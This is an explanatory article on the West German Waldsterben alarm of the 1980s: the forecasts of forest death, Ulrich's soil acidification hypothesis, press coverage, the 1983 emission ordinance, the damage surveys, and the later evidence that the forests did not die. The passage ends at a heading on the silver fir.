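# Waldsterben, the West German forest-death alarm of the 1980s, as a case of overstated doom

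## The alarm of 1979 to 1983 and what was predicted

In the early 1980s, many West Germans expected air pollution to kill whole forests, a prospect popularly called Waldsterben, or "forest death". A soil scientist gave the first warning in 1979. By the summer of 1982, the threat ranked first among the country's environmental problems in a news agency's poll, and in 1983 the federal government set new limits on power-station exhaust. The forests did not die, and *Der Wald stirbt?!*, by von Detten, Metzger and Brüggemeier, reports that forest scientists still disagree about why. Cleaner air may have saved the trees, or the thin crowns that caused the alarm may have been natural variation.

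### Acid rain and two kinds of damage

Coal and oil contain sulfur, which burns to sulfur dioxide. The heat of furnaces and engines also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These gases react in the atmosphere and dissolve in cloud water as sulfuric and nitric acid, which rain, snow and fog carry to the ground. Some of the sulfur settles dry, as gas or dust. The term "acid rain" is used loosely for both the wet and the dry forms.

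Chemists measure acidity by pH, which falls by one unit when the concentration of hydrogen ions rises tenfold. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6 because carbon dioxide from the air makes it slightly acidic. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981), the cover story that made the subject famous, reported a pH of 5.2 at a Black Forest weather station in 1965 and an average of 4.1 for West German rain in 1981. The magazine concluded that the rain had become more than ten times as acidic in sixteen years. The difference between the two figures does correspond to a factor of about 12.6, but it compares a single mountain station with a national average.

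Foresters had known for about a century that sulfur dioxide kills trees. In high concentrations the gas injures the needles directly, and this classical smoke damage occurs near or downwind of smelters and power stations. Kandler recounts in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* that around 1900 conifers died or were badly damaged over several thousand square kilometres of the Rhine-Ruhr industrial region. In the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, gas from lignite plants was still killing the conifers along the ridge in the 1980s. Such damage had an identifiable source, and there were settled procedures for compensating the owners.

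Reports from around 1980 did not fit this pattern. Crowns were thinning and needles yellowing in the Black Forest and the Bavarian Forest, far from heavy industry. According to von Detten and colleagues, the damage unsettled experts because it was widespread, affected trees of every age and all the main species at once, and seemed to develop quickly. In March 1983 the government's council of environmental advisers named it *neuartige Waldschäden* (novel forest damage), which became the official term. The press often treated the two kinds of damage as one. Kandler, a Munich botanist who rejected the pollution explanation, complains that newspapers and television kept showing the dead ridge of the Ore Mountains, a clear case of smoke damage, as typical Waldsterben.

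### Ulrich's soil acidification hypothesis

Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had an explanation for forest damage far from any chimney. Since 1968 his group had measured the substances entering and leaving forest plots in the Solling hills of Lower Saxony, and in 1979 he and two co-workers published the results up to 1976. In *„Lamettasyndrom“ und „Säuresteppe“*, a history of the forest scientists' part in the affair, Schäfer (2012) traces this explanation through Ulrich's writings.

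The process starts with acid carried by the wind from distant sources. In the soil, hydrogen ions displace calcium, magnesium and potassium from the surfaces of clay and humus, and water washes these nutrients down out of reach of the roots. The nutrients neutralise the acid while they last. Once they run low, the soil's pH drops and clay minerals begin to dissolve, releasing aluminium ions. Dissolved aluminium poisons the fine roots that take up water and nutrients. Without these roots, a tree is short of both and less firmly anchored, so a drought, storm or insect attack can kill it.

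Ulrich later added two feedbacks. In 1980 he argued that when trees die and open up the forest edge, polluted air reaches further in and acidifies the soil behind it. He compared the process to a cancer. In November 1981 he said that acid from outside also causes the soil to produce an equal amount of its own. The forest would end up as heath, bog or what he called an "acid steppe".

Ulrich had measured the acid input over eight years, but he had run no experiments in the Solling on how plants respond to aluminium and took that part of his argument from the literature. He had even less evidence linking the argument to trees that were actually dying. He relied on a long-standing, unexplained dieback of silver fir in southern Germany and a colleague's spoken remark about red oaks in the Ruhr. By the end of 1981 he was also attributing street-tree deaths, browsing by deer and Dutch elm disease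 to pollution, although botanists already knew that an imported fungus, carried by a beetle, caused the elm disease. Schäfer judges these added claims close to pure speculation.

Karl Eugen Rehfuess, a forest soil scientist in Munich, replied late in 1981 that the hypothesis was plausible but unproved. Perhaps in answer, Ulrich drew on the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that nobody can prove damage to something as complex as a forest, so scientists can only propose hypotheses and try to refute them. Anyone who rejected his hypothesis, he argued, had to refute it. But as Schäfer points out, Ulrich never set out the whole hypothesis in enough detail for anyone to do so.

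There were several rival explanations:

- **Ozone:** Bernhard Prinz and colleagues at North Rhine-Westphalia's air-pollution agency made it the main trigger in December 1982, because damage also appeared on lime-rich soils.
- **Poor nutrition:** Rehfuess and his Freiburg colleague Zöttl argued in 1983 that sulfur dioxide and ozone made needles lose their nutrients to the rain.
- **Excess nitrogen:** deposited nitrogen would speed up growth at first and ruin the soil in the long run.
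- **Drought:** Rehfuess in 1981 put the damage down mainly to the dry weather of the preceding years.
- **Pathogens:** Horst Courtois, a forest pathologist in Freiburg, blamed fungi, and Kandler proposed an epidemic of microorganisms in November 1983.

Karl Friedrich Wentzel, a veteran of smoke-damage research, thought all this unnecessary and blamed sulfur dioxide in the air, even at low doses. Peter Schütt, a forest botanist in Munich, came to blame the whole mixture of pollutants for stressing the trees.

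Whether sulfur dioxide or ozone was killing the trees mattered for policy. Power stations emitted about 60 percent of West Germany's sulfur dioxide and traffic 2 percent; for nitrogen oxides, from which ozone forms, the shares were 31 and 45 percent. If ozone was the cause, more of the blame shifted from coal to cars. When the responsible minister in North Rhine-Westphalia, a coal state, rushed out the ozone report at a press conference, politicians elsewhere accused him of shielding his state's power stations. He denied it and called for cuts in sulfur dioxide as well.

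### The forecasts

Most of the scientists' predictions described what would happen unless something changed, usually unless emissions fell. Campaigners were less careful. In a magazine article from the election campaign of February 1983, Gerd Billen, of a federation of citizens' environmental groups, said that steppe might cover vast areas of the country as early as 2000 (reproduced in *The Media Warns of “Forest Dieback and Acid Rain”* (1983), German History in Documents and Images). The table compares the main forecasts.

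| Who and when | What would happen, and by when | Condition | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulrich, 1979 | The Solling stands he studied die within years, or decades at most | Acid deposition continues | Göttingen research series |
| Schütt, April 1981 | The forest dies; no date | Things go on as they are | *Welt am Sonntag*, a newspaper |
| Ulrich, October 1981 | The first large forests die within five years | None | *Hamburger Abendblatt*, then Der Spiegel |
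| Walter Liese, head of a federal forest research institute, January 1983 | The forest dies "in the shortest time" | Nothing is done | Conference remark in a newspaper |
| Billen, February 1983 | Steppe might cover vast areas by 2000 | None given | News magazine |
| Hansjochen Schröter, Freiburg, 1983 | All trees on Baden-Württemberg's monitoring plots are dead in five to ten years | Damage keeps its pace or accelerates | Forestry journals |
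| Ulrich, May 1983 | All forests die; no date | Emissions do not fall | Conference paper in a forestry journal |
| German Board of Forest Economy, 1983 | 10 million cubic metres of extra felling in 1984 | None given | A 1984 publication by Pfleiderer, cited by Kandler |
| No named author | Spruce and pine with symptoms need felling within three years | None given | Kandler, without a specific source |
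| No named author | Black Forest spruce and fir die within ten years | None given | Kandler, without a specific source |

The deadlines in the last two rows need caution because later critics often quote them. Kandler lists both among the claims of the Waldsterben camp, which he attributes collectively to Ulrich, Schütt and the press, without saying who set which. The ten-year figure may come from Schröter, who watched crowns thin on his plots from 1980 to 1982 and drew up three scenarios. In one, which he thought unlikely, the disease subsided. In the others, every tree was dead after nine years if the disease continued steadily, or five if it sped up. The Black Forest is in Baden-Württemberg, so someone may have turned a statement about monitoring plots into one about a mountain range, but this is a guess based on the similar numbers. The three-year deadline has no traceable author. The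 felling forecast is better documented, and its 10 million cubic metres was about a fifth of the normal annual harvest.

On 10 October 1981 the *Hamburger Abendblatt* quoted Ulrich as saying that the first large forests would die within five years, at the latest after the next hot summer, and were past saving. Five weeks later *Der Spiegel* reprinted the remark without mentioning the hot summer. A caption under his photograph also dropped the word "first", so it described large forests in general as past saving. The magazine made the forecast stronger, but Ulrich himself had set the five-year deadline and said the forests could not be saved.

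Schäfer finds that whenever the scientists predicted the death of the forest as a whole, they attached a condition. He argues that an unconditional prediction would have defeated their purpose, since nobody would cut emissions to save a forest that was doomed anyway. But Ulrich more than once made unconditional predictions about part of the forest. In 1982 he said that wherever damage was already visible, the trees would die whatever anyone did. In October 1983 he said that a third of the forest area showed symptoms of dying. Together, the two statements imply that a third of the standing forest would die under any policy, a forecast that can be checked without knowing what would have happened if the air had been dirtier.

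The short deadlines had a weak basis. The researchers extrapolated from two or three years of uncertain survey data, although people in their field normally think in decades. Many also believed that a forest is in a delicate balance that is permanently upset once pollution passes some limit, so any delay looked dangerous. Schütt allowed five to ten years for action. In 1984 two botanists, Lichtenthaler and Buschmann, allowed only two, a figure for which Schäfer sees no scientific foundation.

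### How the alarm spread

Ulrich supplied the theory, and Schütt did most to publicise it. Schütt was the recognised authority on the silver fir dieback, and as late as 1977 he had thought a direct link with pollution unlikely. By 1980 he was recommending Ulrich's hypothesis in a timber-trade journal. In January 1981 he asked in the same journal whether spruce would start dying as fir had, and in February 1982 he added beech and pine, so his warning now covered the whole forest. He included reservations in each article but spoke more freely to reporters, telling the magazine *Stern* in September 1981, "I am afraid."

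National coverage began in December 1979 with a *Spiegel* report on the "mysterious" death of firs. Newspapers then combined reports from Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia into a national story, and by May 1981 they were using the word Waldsterben. The breakthrough came on 16 November 1981, when *Der Spiegel* put the dying forest on its cover and began a three-part series. In the first article, it called the damage the first omen of a worldwide environmental disaster and went on to discuss lung cancer, smog deaths and the crumbling stone of Cologne Cathedral.

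Schäfer traced the series' many expert quotations, which seemed to come from interviews, and found that many had been taken from other papers. Ulrich's five-year prediction came from the *Abendblatt*, and Wentzel's "time bomb" ticking in the woods came from the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of July. Schütt's remark that the sight of the Bavarian Forest brought tears to the eyes had appeared in *Welt am Sonntag* in April, but it was about the spruces, and *Der Spiegel* applied it to the firs. The reporters also quoted the Freiburg botanist Helmut Braun on the threat to the elm as though he were another witness to the dying forest, although he was then one of the few open sceptics.

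Rudi Holzberger, who later studied the press coverage, found that journalists had done little research of their own, and these borrowings fit his finding. They also chose which experts to quote. For the 1981 Christmas issue of *Die Zeit*'s magazine, a reporter asked a Hamburg wood biologist about the health of the beech, and he declined to commit himself. The reporter then turned to Schütt, who said that the German forests as a whole were in danger. But the press did not invent the alarm, since the gloomiest statements in print came from professors, some of whom said the same things at conferences and parliamentary hearings.

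An appeal signed by 132 forest scientists in March 1983 showed how widely their colleagues agreed. It was addressed to the government and citizens of the Federal Republic. The signatories came from all three university forestry faculties, from wood biology at Hamburg and from three technical colleges, and they included Ulrich, Schütt and Rehfuess, who agreed on little else. The appeal was milder than the headlines of the time. It said that much suggested air pollution was the essential cause of the dying of fir, spruce and pine, although a complete chain of proof was missing. The signatories warned against waiting for that proof, because by then it might be too late, and asked for tighter limits on pollutants, exhaust gas cleaning at all large furnaces, cleaner engines and energy saving.

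von Detten and colleagues describe the appeal as a bid for public attention. If so, it failed: a few politicians wrote back, and Schäfer found hardly any coverage in the mass media. It is therefore better evidence of what the profession believed than of what alarmed the public. The government's council of advisers took a similar line in the same month. Everything suggested, it wrote, that the novel damage would not exist without air pollution, yet it had no generally convincing answer to the question of how much of the damage pollution explained.

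### The early dissenters

Braun had objected before the cover story appeared. In the summer of 1981 he wrote that the supposed new disease of spruce was ordinary damage by honey fungus, a common root parasite, and that the "unfortunate term" *Fichtensterben*, spruce death, should disappear. At a meeting of experts in the federal agriculture ministry that July, he also ruled out pollution as a cause of the fir disease, arguing that the disease was 200 years old. He suspected viruses, other microbes or fir lice. By the spring of 1983, however, he too was arguing that air pollutants were damaging the trees.

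Kandler names Binns and Redfern, who published in 1982, beside Braun as rare exceptions to the general acceptance of the Waldsterben scenarios, but there were others. At the end of 1981 Helmut Schmidt-Vogt, who taught silviculture at Freiburg, saw no acute danger of a spruce die-off. Dietrich Mülder made perhaps the most damaging point in a 1983 report for the government's advisers. He wrote that a forest's condition fluctuates from year to year, so there was no fixed baseline for showing that the damage was increasing. In January 1983 Kandler himself brought old descriptions of sick firs and spruces to a conference near Munich to show that the symptoms were not new. Rehfuess, who did think pollution was involved, predicted in June that closer study would show some of the damage to be long familiar.

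Prinz objected to how the debate was conducted. In June 1983 he told a meeting of engineers that some professors now spent more time on television than in their institutes, and that they had begun not only to speak simply but to think in alarmingly simple terms. He feared that the public would lose all trust in science if scientists demanded great sacrifices for the forest and the remedy then failed.

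Few of these doubts were reasons to oppose cleaner air. At the ministry meeting in July 1981, Ulrich blamed the soil, Wentzel the air, Rehfuess the weather and Braun disease, but the minutes record apparent agreement that the legal limits for sulfur dioxide should be lowered.

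## Emission controls and forest surveys, 1983 to the early 1990s

Both sides of parliament were concerned about the forests before the government changed in the autumn of 1982. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, had formally asked the cabinet about acid rain and Waldsterben. The interior minister answered for the federal government (Bundesregierung) in *Luftverunreinigung, saurer Regen und Waldsterben* (1982). He wrote that the dying of firs was an old and well-described phenomenon, but that the damage the states were now reporting was more extensive than any known before. Within weeks, Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats were in office and had to deal with the problem themselves.

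### Why a conservative government moved fast

Before the March 1983 election, every large party promised immediate action. Voters confirmed Kohl's coalition and sent the Greens into parliament for the first time. From 1983 to 1985, the public ranked fighting Waldsterben second only to unemployment among political priorities. The forest was an easier cause for conservatives than nuclear power, which had split the country in the 1970s. Von Detten and colleagues describe how foresters, church circles and youth groups campaigned for the forest alongside environmentalists, and how many of them spoke of it as a piece of the German homeland.

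Officials had recognised the long-distance spread of exhaust gases as a serious problem in the 1970s, and they had already worked out most of the later measures and partly prepared them. Economic policymakers and lobbyists had held these up during the slump of that decade, but the forest-death alarm overcame their resistance. Without the earlier preparation, public pressure would hardly have produced a detailed regulation within four months of the election.

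The government still had to justify expensive rules against a cause that nobody had proved. It relied on the precautionary principle, which until then had mainly meant preventing environmental harm instead of cleaning it up afterwards. In their 1983 report, the government's environmental advisers argued for a wider version that would let the state act on scientific indications and plausible arguments, without clear proof of cause and effect. Under this version, it was enough that pollutants probably contributed to the damage, even as one cause among several. The research ministry soon went further. In October 1983, according to *Waldsterben und Luftverschmutzung* (1984), it told a parliamentary committee that man-made air pollution had to count as the most important cause of the disease.

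The government refused to impose a general speed limit on the motorways, although a fairly large part of the population favoured one to cut exhaust gases. It also did not take up the Greens' demands for alternative energy and a different energy law. Von Detten and colleagues see a pattern in which ministers acted where a technical device could clean the air without slowing economic growth.

### The rules for power stations and cars

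The Large Combustion Plant Ordinance came into force on 1 July 1983. It covered furnaces with a heat output of 50 megawatts or more, which emitted about 70 percent of the country's sulfur dioxide and a third of its nitrogen oxides in 1982. New coal-fired plants above 300 megawatts could emit at most 400 milligrams of sulfur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust and at most 15 percent of the sulfur in their fuel (Bundesregierung 1990). Operators could have met the first limit by buying low-sulfur coal, but the second in practice required flue-gas desulfurization, usually by spraying the exhaust with a limestone slurry that binds the sulfur as gypsum. This left low-sulfur fuel for smaller plants, where a scrubber would have cost too much for the result. Coal plants between 100 and 300 megawatts could emit up to 2,000 milligrams of sulfur dioxide per cubic metre and up to 40 percent of the sulfur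 in their fuel.

The ordinance also applied to existing plants, which produced most of the pollution. Operators who wanted to keep a large plant running indefinitely had to bring it up to standard by 1 July 1988. A large plant with no more than 30,000 operating hours left, about three and a half years of continuous running, could emit 2,500 milligrams, or in some cases more. From 1993 every old plant had to meet the limits for new ones.

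By July 1984 the West German electricity companies had decided to fit scrubbers to about three quarters of their coal-fired capacity, some 37,000 megawatts, and close the other 12,000, as the Bundesregierung (1985) told parliament. The scrubbers would require an estimated 15 billion marks of investment by 1988. Between 1983 and 1989 the companies invested 23.6 billion marks in environmental protection of all kinds, about a quarter of their total investment.

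In April 1984 the federal and state environment ministers added a stricter limit for nitrogen oxides, 200 milligrams per cubic metre for large coal plants. The European Community modelled its 1988 directive on the German ordinance but demanded much less of old plants. The directive would have allowed West Germany's large plants to emit 1.3 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in 1993, while the government expected them to emit 0.4 million.

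Controls on cars took longer because exhaust standards needed agreement within the European Community. From the summer of 1983 the West German government pressed for limits equivalent to the American ones, which required catalytic converters, and for unleaded petrol, since lead ruins a converter. The member states agreed on the outlines in 1985. West Germany then used tax breaks to encourage sales of cleaner cars and banned leaded regular petrol from February 1988. From October 1988 it required new cars with engines over two litres to have a regulated three-way catalyst, the most effective type of converter. By December 1989 about 76 percent of newly registered petrol cars had one. Because old cars stay on the road for years, the share among all petrol cars was only 15 percent at the start of 1990.

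### How far sulfur dioxide fell, and when

Official statistics give West German emissions at four-year intervals. The table adds the government's figure for 1980 and an estimate for 1983 that a British minister gave to parliament (Hansard, 1986). The tonnages for power stations are calculated from their percentage shares of the total.

| Year | Total sulfur dioxide, million tonnes | Of which power and district-heating stations |
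|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1978 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 3.2 | – |
| 1982 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1983 | 2.75 | – |
| 1986 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1993 (government forecast of 1990) | under 1.3 | – |

Emissions fell by 0.8 million tonnes between 1970 and 1982 and by another 0.7 million in the next four years. The earlier fall came from sources such as factories and home heating, since power stations emitted slightly more in 1982 than in 1970. Power stations accounted for well over half of the later fall, even though the retrofit deadline was not until 1988. If the forecast for 1993 was right, about two thirds of the fall since 1970 came after the ordinance.

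The Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, credits the ordinance with larger cuts in the western states by 1993, of 89 percent for sulfur dioxide and 72 percent for nitrogen oxides. These percentages probably refer only to the plants under the ordinance. Traffic was the largest source of nitrogen oxides, so total emissions could hardly have fallen by 72 percent while most cars still had no catalytic converter. Total nitrogen oxide emissions rose from 2.8 million tonnes in 1982 to 3.0 million in 1986.

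Sulphur dioxide figures from 1990 onwards usually include the East. The Umweltbundesamt's *Schwefeldioxid-Emissionen nach Quellkategorien* (2026) gives emissions for the united country as 5.5 million tonnes in 1990 and 1.7 million in 1995. East Germany alone had emitted 5.2 million in 1989, according to the *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1990* (1990). Most of the fall therefore came from the East and is little evidence of the 1983 ordinance's effect.

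Concentrations in the air followed a different course from emissions. In the Rhine-Ruhr region, the annual mean for sulfur dioxide fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 in the late 1980s. Kandler distinguishes three steps: better plants and different fuels in the 1960s, higher chimneys from the early 1970s, and desulfurization from 1983. He stresses that the air in industrial areas and city centres had already improved drastically before the alarm began. That is true of the places where people and monitoring stations were concentrated, but higher chimneys only carried the same amount of sulfur further away, possibly into forests it had not reached before. The clean-up of the Ruhr before 1983 is therefore poor evidence that distant forests were receiving less acid. Levels of the other suspected pollutants improved little anywhere. In the forests, nitrogen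 dioxide stayed at the same level, and ozone did not change throughout the 1980s.

### How surveyors graded a tree

In 1982 the forest authorities decided to survey the damage every year. They carried out the first survey in 1983, and from 1984 all the states used the same method. Surveyors visited plots on a 4-by-4-kilometre grid, estimated by eye how much foliage each sample tree was missing, and assigned the tree to a damage class.

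| Damage class | Foliage missing | Official description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 10 percent | healthy |
| 1 | 11 to 25 percent | slightly damaged |
| 2 | 26 to 60 percent | moderately damaged |
| 3 | 61 to 99 percent | severely damaged |
| 4 | 100 percent | dead |

Suppose a surveyor judges that a spruce is missing 30 percent of its needles. The tree belongs in class 2, though the surveyor may move it up to class 3 if many of the remaining needles are yellow. If the surveyor had put the loss at 25 percent, a difference that is hard to see from the ground, the tree would have been in class 1. The ministry then converted the tree counts into area. If 250 of 1,000 equally weighted trees fell into classes 2 to 4, it reported that a quarter of the forest area showed at least moderate damage, even though those trees were scattered among healthy ones.

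Trees can replace lost foliage, and a tree with 30 to 60 percent less of it, a range that covers nearly all of class 2, can still grow at an average rate. But the scale runs from healthy to dead, which makes the thinned crowns of class 1 look like the first stage of a fatal illness, and many experts read them that way. Von Detten and colleagues describe how these experts compared needles to vital organs, whose loss could only end in death.

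Counting class 1 as damaged made the forest look much worse. In Bavaria's public forests, an average of 25 percent of the area was in classes 2 to 4 between 1984 and 1992, and another 39 percent was in class 1, so almost two thirds of the forest could be called sick. As late as January 2008, the environmental organisation BUND announced that more than two thirds of Germany's forest was sick. That figure must have included class 1, since only 27 percent of the trees were in classes 2 to 4 in 2009.

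### The missing baseline

Forest inventories did not record crown thinning before 1983, so the first surveys could show how many crowns were thin but not whether the number had risen since 1950 or 1900. As a substitute for earlier records, Kandler used a 1924 account by the Bavarian forester Karl Rebel, who described a "heat disease" after dry summers. Rebel judged between 21 and 51 percent of the forest area, depending on the region, to be endangered or incurably ill. Kandler equates this with the modern classes 1 to 3, which makes Bavaria's forests in the 1920s look much like those of the 1980s. But Rebel made his estimates without a sampling grid or fixed thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

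In 1989 Fritz Schweingruber, a Swiss tree-ring researcher, published an evaluation of about 2,000 clearly recognisable spruces on picture postcards of Swiss mountain forests. On cards from before 1925, between 16 and 41 percent of the trees had lost enough foliage to be rated class 2 or 3. On cards from 1975 to 1985 the figure was 16 to 21 percent, about the same as in the Swiss forest surveys of the time.

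The cards are good evidence that thin-crowned spruces were common long before the alarm, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because photographers pick their views and may have liked weathered trees at the edge of a picture. They also cover only one species in the Swiss mountains, so they cannot settle whether the beeches and oaks of West Germany had changed.

### The forests to 1992

According to Kandler, the annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 showed no steep rise in damage and no progression of trees from the lower damage classes through the higher ones to death. Spruce and pine, the two main conifers and the species that had caused the original alarm, were in slightly better condition in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s. Beech and oak got distinctly worse. Their damage overtook that of the conifers in 1987 and accounted for all of the slight increase in the overall figure.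 These opposite trends were not visible in the single national percentage.

Averages could also have hidden a steady loss of trees, with newly damaged trees replacing the dead. Swiss surveyors tested this by returning to about 7,500 marked trees. Between 1987 and 1989, many trees' damage ratings changed by more than ten percentage points, in both directions, and improvement was more common among trees in the higher damage classes. Errors in judging by eye would produce some of this pattern, since a tree rated too harshly one year will tend to get a better rating later. Even so, the result does not fit a disease that only progresses.

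Kandler followed one spruce in Munich in detail. Its growth started to decline in 1969 and reached its low point in the dry summer of 1976, when the tree began to lose needles. Growth was recovering by 1980, but the crown kept thinning until 1982, when the tree was in class 3 and a surveyor would have graded it as severely damaged despite its recovery. By 1987 it was back in class 1.

Foresters usually remove dying trees, so a survey of standing trees can miss deaths. Most of those deaths would appear in felling records, which show no substantial extra felling, although the German Board of Forest Economy had expected 10 million cubic metres of it in 1984 alone. Timber prices did not collapse either, which they would have done if owners had rushed to sell dying stands. Kandler reports no increase in mortality.

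Growth did not suffer either. Tree rings from many regions narrowed sharply in the dry mid-1970s but show no lasting decline after that. In a sample of 260 spruces from the hills south and east of the Ruhr, rings from 1983 to 1988 were 10 percent wider than the reference value. Inventories of the public forests in four southern states, which covered a larger area, also showed that growth had not suffered.

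| State and latest inventory | Classes 2 to 4, average 1984–1992 | Change in annual growth | Change in standing timber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, 1986–1990 | 25% | +3% | +4% |
| Baden-Württemberg, 1981–1990 | 20% | +3% | +10% |
| Hesse, 1981–1990 | 19% | +12% | +9% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, 1987–1990 | 10% | +4% | +3% |

The changes are relative to the previous inventory in each state. The stock of timber grew even in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, which had the highest damage levels in West Germany. These inventories cover only government and corporation-owned forest, roughly 30 percent of the total. Faster growth also does not prove that the trees were healthy. A decade of wide tree rings does not rule out the excess-nitrogen hypothesis, which predicted a growth spurt before the soil deteriorated.

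Nearly all of these comparisons come from Kandler, who had opposed the pollution theory since 1983, but they rest on official surveys and inventories. They are enough to judge the forecasts that set a date or were unconditional. Kandler's *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany* gives 1990 to 1992 as the deadline for all spruce and fir on Baden-Württemberg's observation plots. In the years up to that deadline, an average of 80 percent of the state's public forest was healthy or only slightly damaged. Ulrich's five years for the first large forests ran out in October 1986, when the country still emitted three quarters as much sulfur dioxide as in 1982. His statements implying that a third of the forest would be lost under any policy were also wrong, since deaths had not risen a decade later, and emission cuts cannot excuse that error. The forecasts that depended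 on unchanged emissions are harder to judge because emissions changed.

### Research money and fading attention

Alongside the emission rules, the government spent 465 million marks between 1982 and 1995 on about 850 projects to find the cause of the forest damage. Researchers examined more than 100 hypotheses, among them radioactivity and microwaves, and none won general acceptance. Many scientists settled on the idea of a "complex disease" with many interacting causes. Von Detten and colleagues call the term practically worthless as science, because every hypothesis fits under it and no result can refute it. But it allowed rival disciplines to keep working side by side and supported requests for more money. The more lasting result of the research was a broad field of forest ecosystem studies, with regular monitoring of soils, nutrition and growth.

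Newspaper and broadcast coverage was clearly declining by 1986 at the latest, two years before the scrubbers had to be working, and coverage in scientific journals declined somewhat later. Most of the large research projects ended in the 1990s with little notice. Politicians turned to other subjects once they had passed the measures, although each year's survey still brought a debate in parliament and a round of gloomy press reports. In 1989 the agriculture ministry renamed its annual forest damage report the forest condition report. Public opinion changed more slowly. In a representative poll in 1988, about two thirds of respondents took a negative view of the forest's future, and 24 percent thought it was past saving.

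## Exaggeration or averted disaster: the dispute since the 1990s

In February 1993 a panel of experts on forest damage, with Ulrich among its spokesmen, declared that scientists no longer feared a large-scale Waldsterben, provided that efforts to cut emissions continued. That December Schütt told a weekly newspaper, "I think I was wrong", and asked how he could have known that spruces missing two thirds of their needles would live another eight or ten years. In 1994 Kandler rejected the whole theory in a German science magazine. Schäfer found no scientific reply to that article, and the researchers have since disagreed mostly in remarks to journalists.

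People on both sides often fail to distinguish three claims: that air pollution harmed some trees, that it would have killed most West German forests if it had stayed at its 1980 level, and that the controls of the 1980s prevented this. Evidence that pollution harmed some trees does not show that most forests would have died, and the controls can have prevented mass death only if it would otherwise have happened.

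### Kandler's case against the pollution theory

Researchers in the Bavarian Forest and the Alps tested directly whether the air was harming spruce needles. For up to four years, they enclosed branches, still attached to their trees, in air-conditioned chambers supplied with either ordinary site air or purified air. If pollutants were poisoning the needles, the branches in purified air should have photosynthesised better. Kandler reports no difference in photosynthesis or respiration. This is evidence against direct poisoning, roughly Wentzel's explanation, at the concentrations found at those sites. It has little bearing on Ulrich's explanation, in which the damage starts at the roots, because both sets of branches drew water from untreated soil.

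Neuland, Bömelberg and Tenhagen (1990) statistically analysed all 7,016 sites of the 1985 damage survey. They compared the damage in classes 2 to 4 with tree age, soil, weather and pollution data from about 100 monitoring stations. Damage was greater among older trees, at higher altitudes and on flat, fast-draining soils. It was not correlated with sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide in the air, or with the sulfate and nitrate reaching the ground. Crowns were fullest on acid soils and thinnest on well-buffered, lime-rich ones, the opposite of what Ulrich's theory implies.

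There was one station for every seventy sites, so most of the pollution values must have been rough estimates, and such errors tend to hide a real correlation. The soil finding does not have this weakness, but lime-rich soils are often shallow and dry, so drought may have thinned the crowns there. Kandler also does not list ozone among the pollutants in the comparison. Prinz had blamed ozone partly because he saw damage on lime-rich soils, so the study is better evidence against Ulrich than against Prinz.

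The most direct test of the soil theory took place in the Höglwald, a Bavarian spruce forest on acid soil. Experimenters limed one plot of 80-year-old trees in the first year and treated another for six years with artificial rain of pH 2.7, about 25 times as acidic as the average West German rain of 1981. After eight years, compared with an untreated plot, the crowns on the acid-treated plot had improved slightly and those on the limed plot had deteriorated slightly. The experiment covered a single stand whose trees had grown up on acid soil, and eight years is short for a process that Ulrich sometimes said would take decades. But the acid dose was very high, and the result is hard to reconcile with his warning that the first large forests would die within five years.

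Kandler also argued that, because each species has its own sensitivity to pollution, the beeches and oaks should not have become more damaged than the conifers in 1987 unless the pollution had changed. Sulfur dioxide was in fact falling, while ozone stayed level, as did nitrogen dioxide in the forests. This change could explain why the conifers improved, but not why the beeches and oaks got worse.

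Kandler concluded from this evidence that air pollution was unlikely to be even a significant contributing factor in the novel forest damage. He called Waldsterben "a problem of awareness" because, in his view, people had begun to see environmental ruin in tree crowns that foresters once thought normal. His tests are strong evidence against rapid, general forest death from polluted air or soil. They are weaker evidence against a modest effect on some species in some places, because a coarse regression or an experiment on one stand could easily miss it.

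### Where sulfur dioxide did kill trees

Nobody disputes the destruction in the Ore Mountains and the neighbouring lignite districts. Hruška, Oulehle and colleagues (2023) report in *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification* that pollution heavily damaged 1.5 million hectares of forest on the Czech side. On about 40,000 hectares, the trees, mainly spruce, died or were felled to salvage the timber. The annual mean sulfur dioxide concentration there peaked at 130 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1970s, more than four times the Rhine-Ruhr level of the late 1980s.

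Many West Germans expected their own forests to end up like the dead ridge. To find out what had harmed the trees, Hruška and colleagues took cores from 15 dominant spruces at each of their sites and compared the width of the annual rings with sulfur dioxide in the air, acid deposition, weather and soil chemistry. The rings narrowed in the 1970s and widened again in the 1990s, closely matching changes in sulfur dioxide concentrations. Czech power stations installed scrubbers between 1993 and 1999, about a decade after the West German ordinance.

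The soil did not recover with the trees. At one site, base saturation, the share of the soil's binding sites that hold nutrients such as calcium and magnesium, fell from 6 percent in 1994 to 3 percent in 2018 at a depth of 20 to 40 centimetres, although far less acid was reaching the soil. Spruces on land that foresters had limed three times grew about as well as those on unlimed land. In the winter of 1995–96, when ice with a pH below 3 coated the needles, growth dropped sharply, but it soon returned to its earlier level. The sample included only surviving trees, because foresters had cleared most of the old stands. Even so, the pattern suggests that pollution injured the trees through their needles, as Wentzel had argued, rather than by slowly poisoning their roots, as Ulrich had claimed.

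In West Germany too, trees responded to cleaner air. Kandler himself reports that conifers in the Rhine-Ruhr region recovered promptly and that spruce and lichens returned to places where they had been missing for almost a century. He concludes that sulfur dioxide caused the classical smoke damage and that other pollutants contributed little. Hauck, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid recovery of stem increment in Norway spruce at reduced SO2 levels*, studied spruces at different altitudes in the Harz, a range that straddled the inner German border. Trees in exposed high forests had grown poorly while sulfur dioxide levels were high, and their growth recovered rapidly as the levels fell. But some of the sulfur that damaged West German mountain forests came from East German and Czech lignite, which the West German ordinance did not cover.

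### The silver fir

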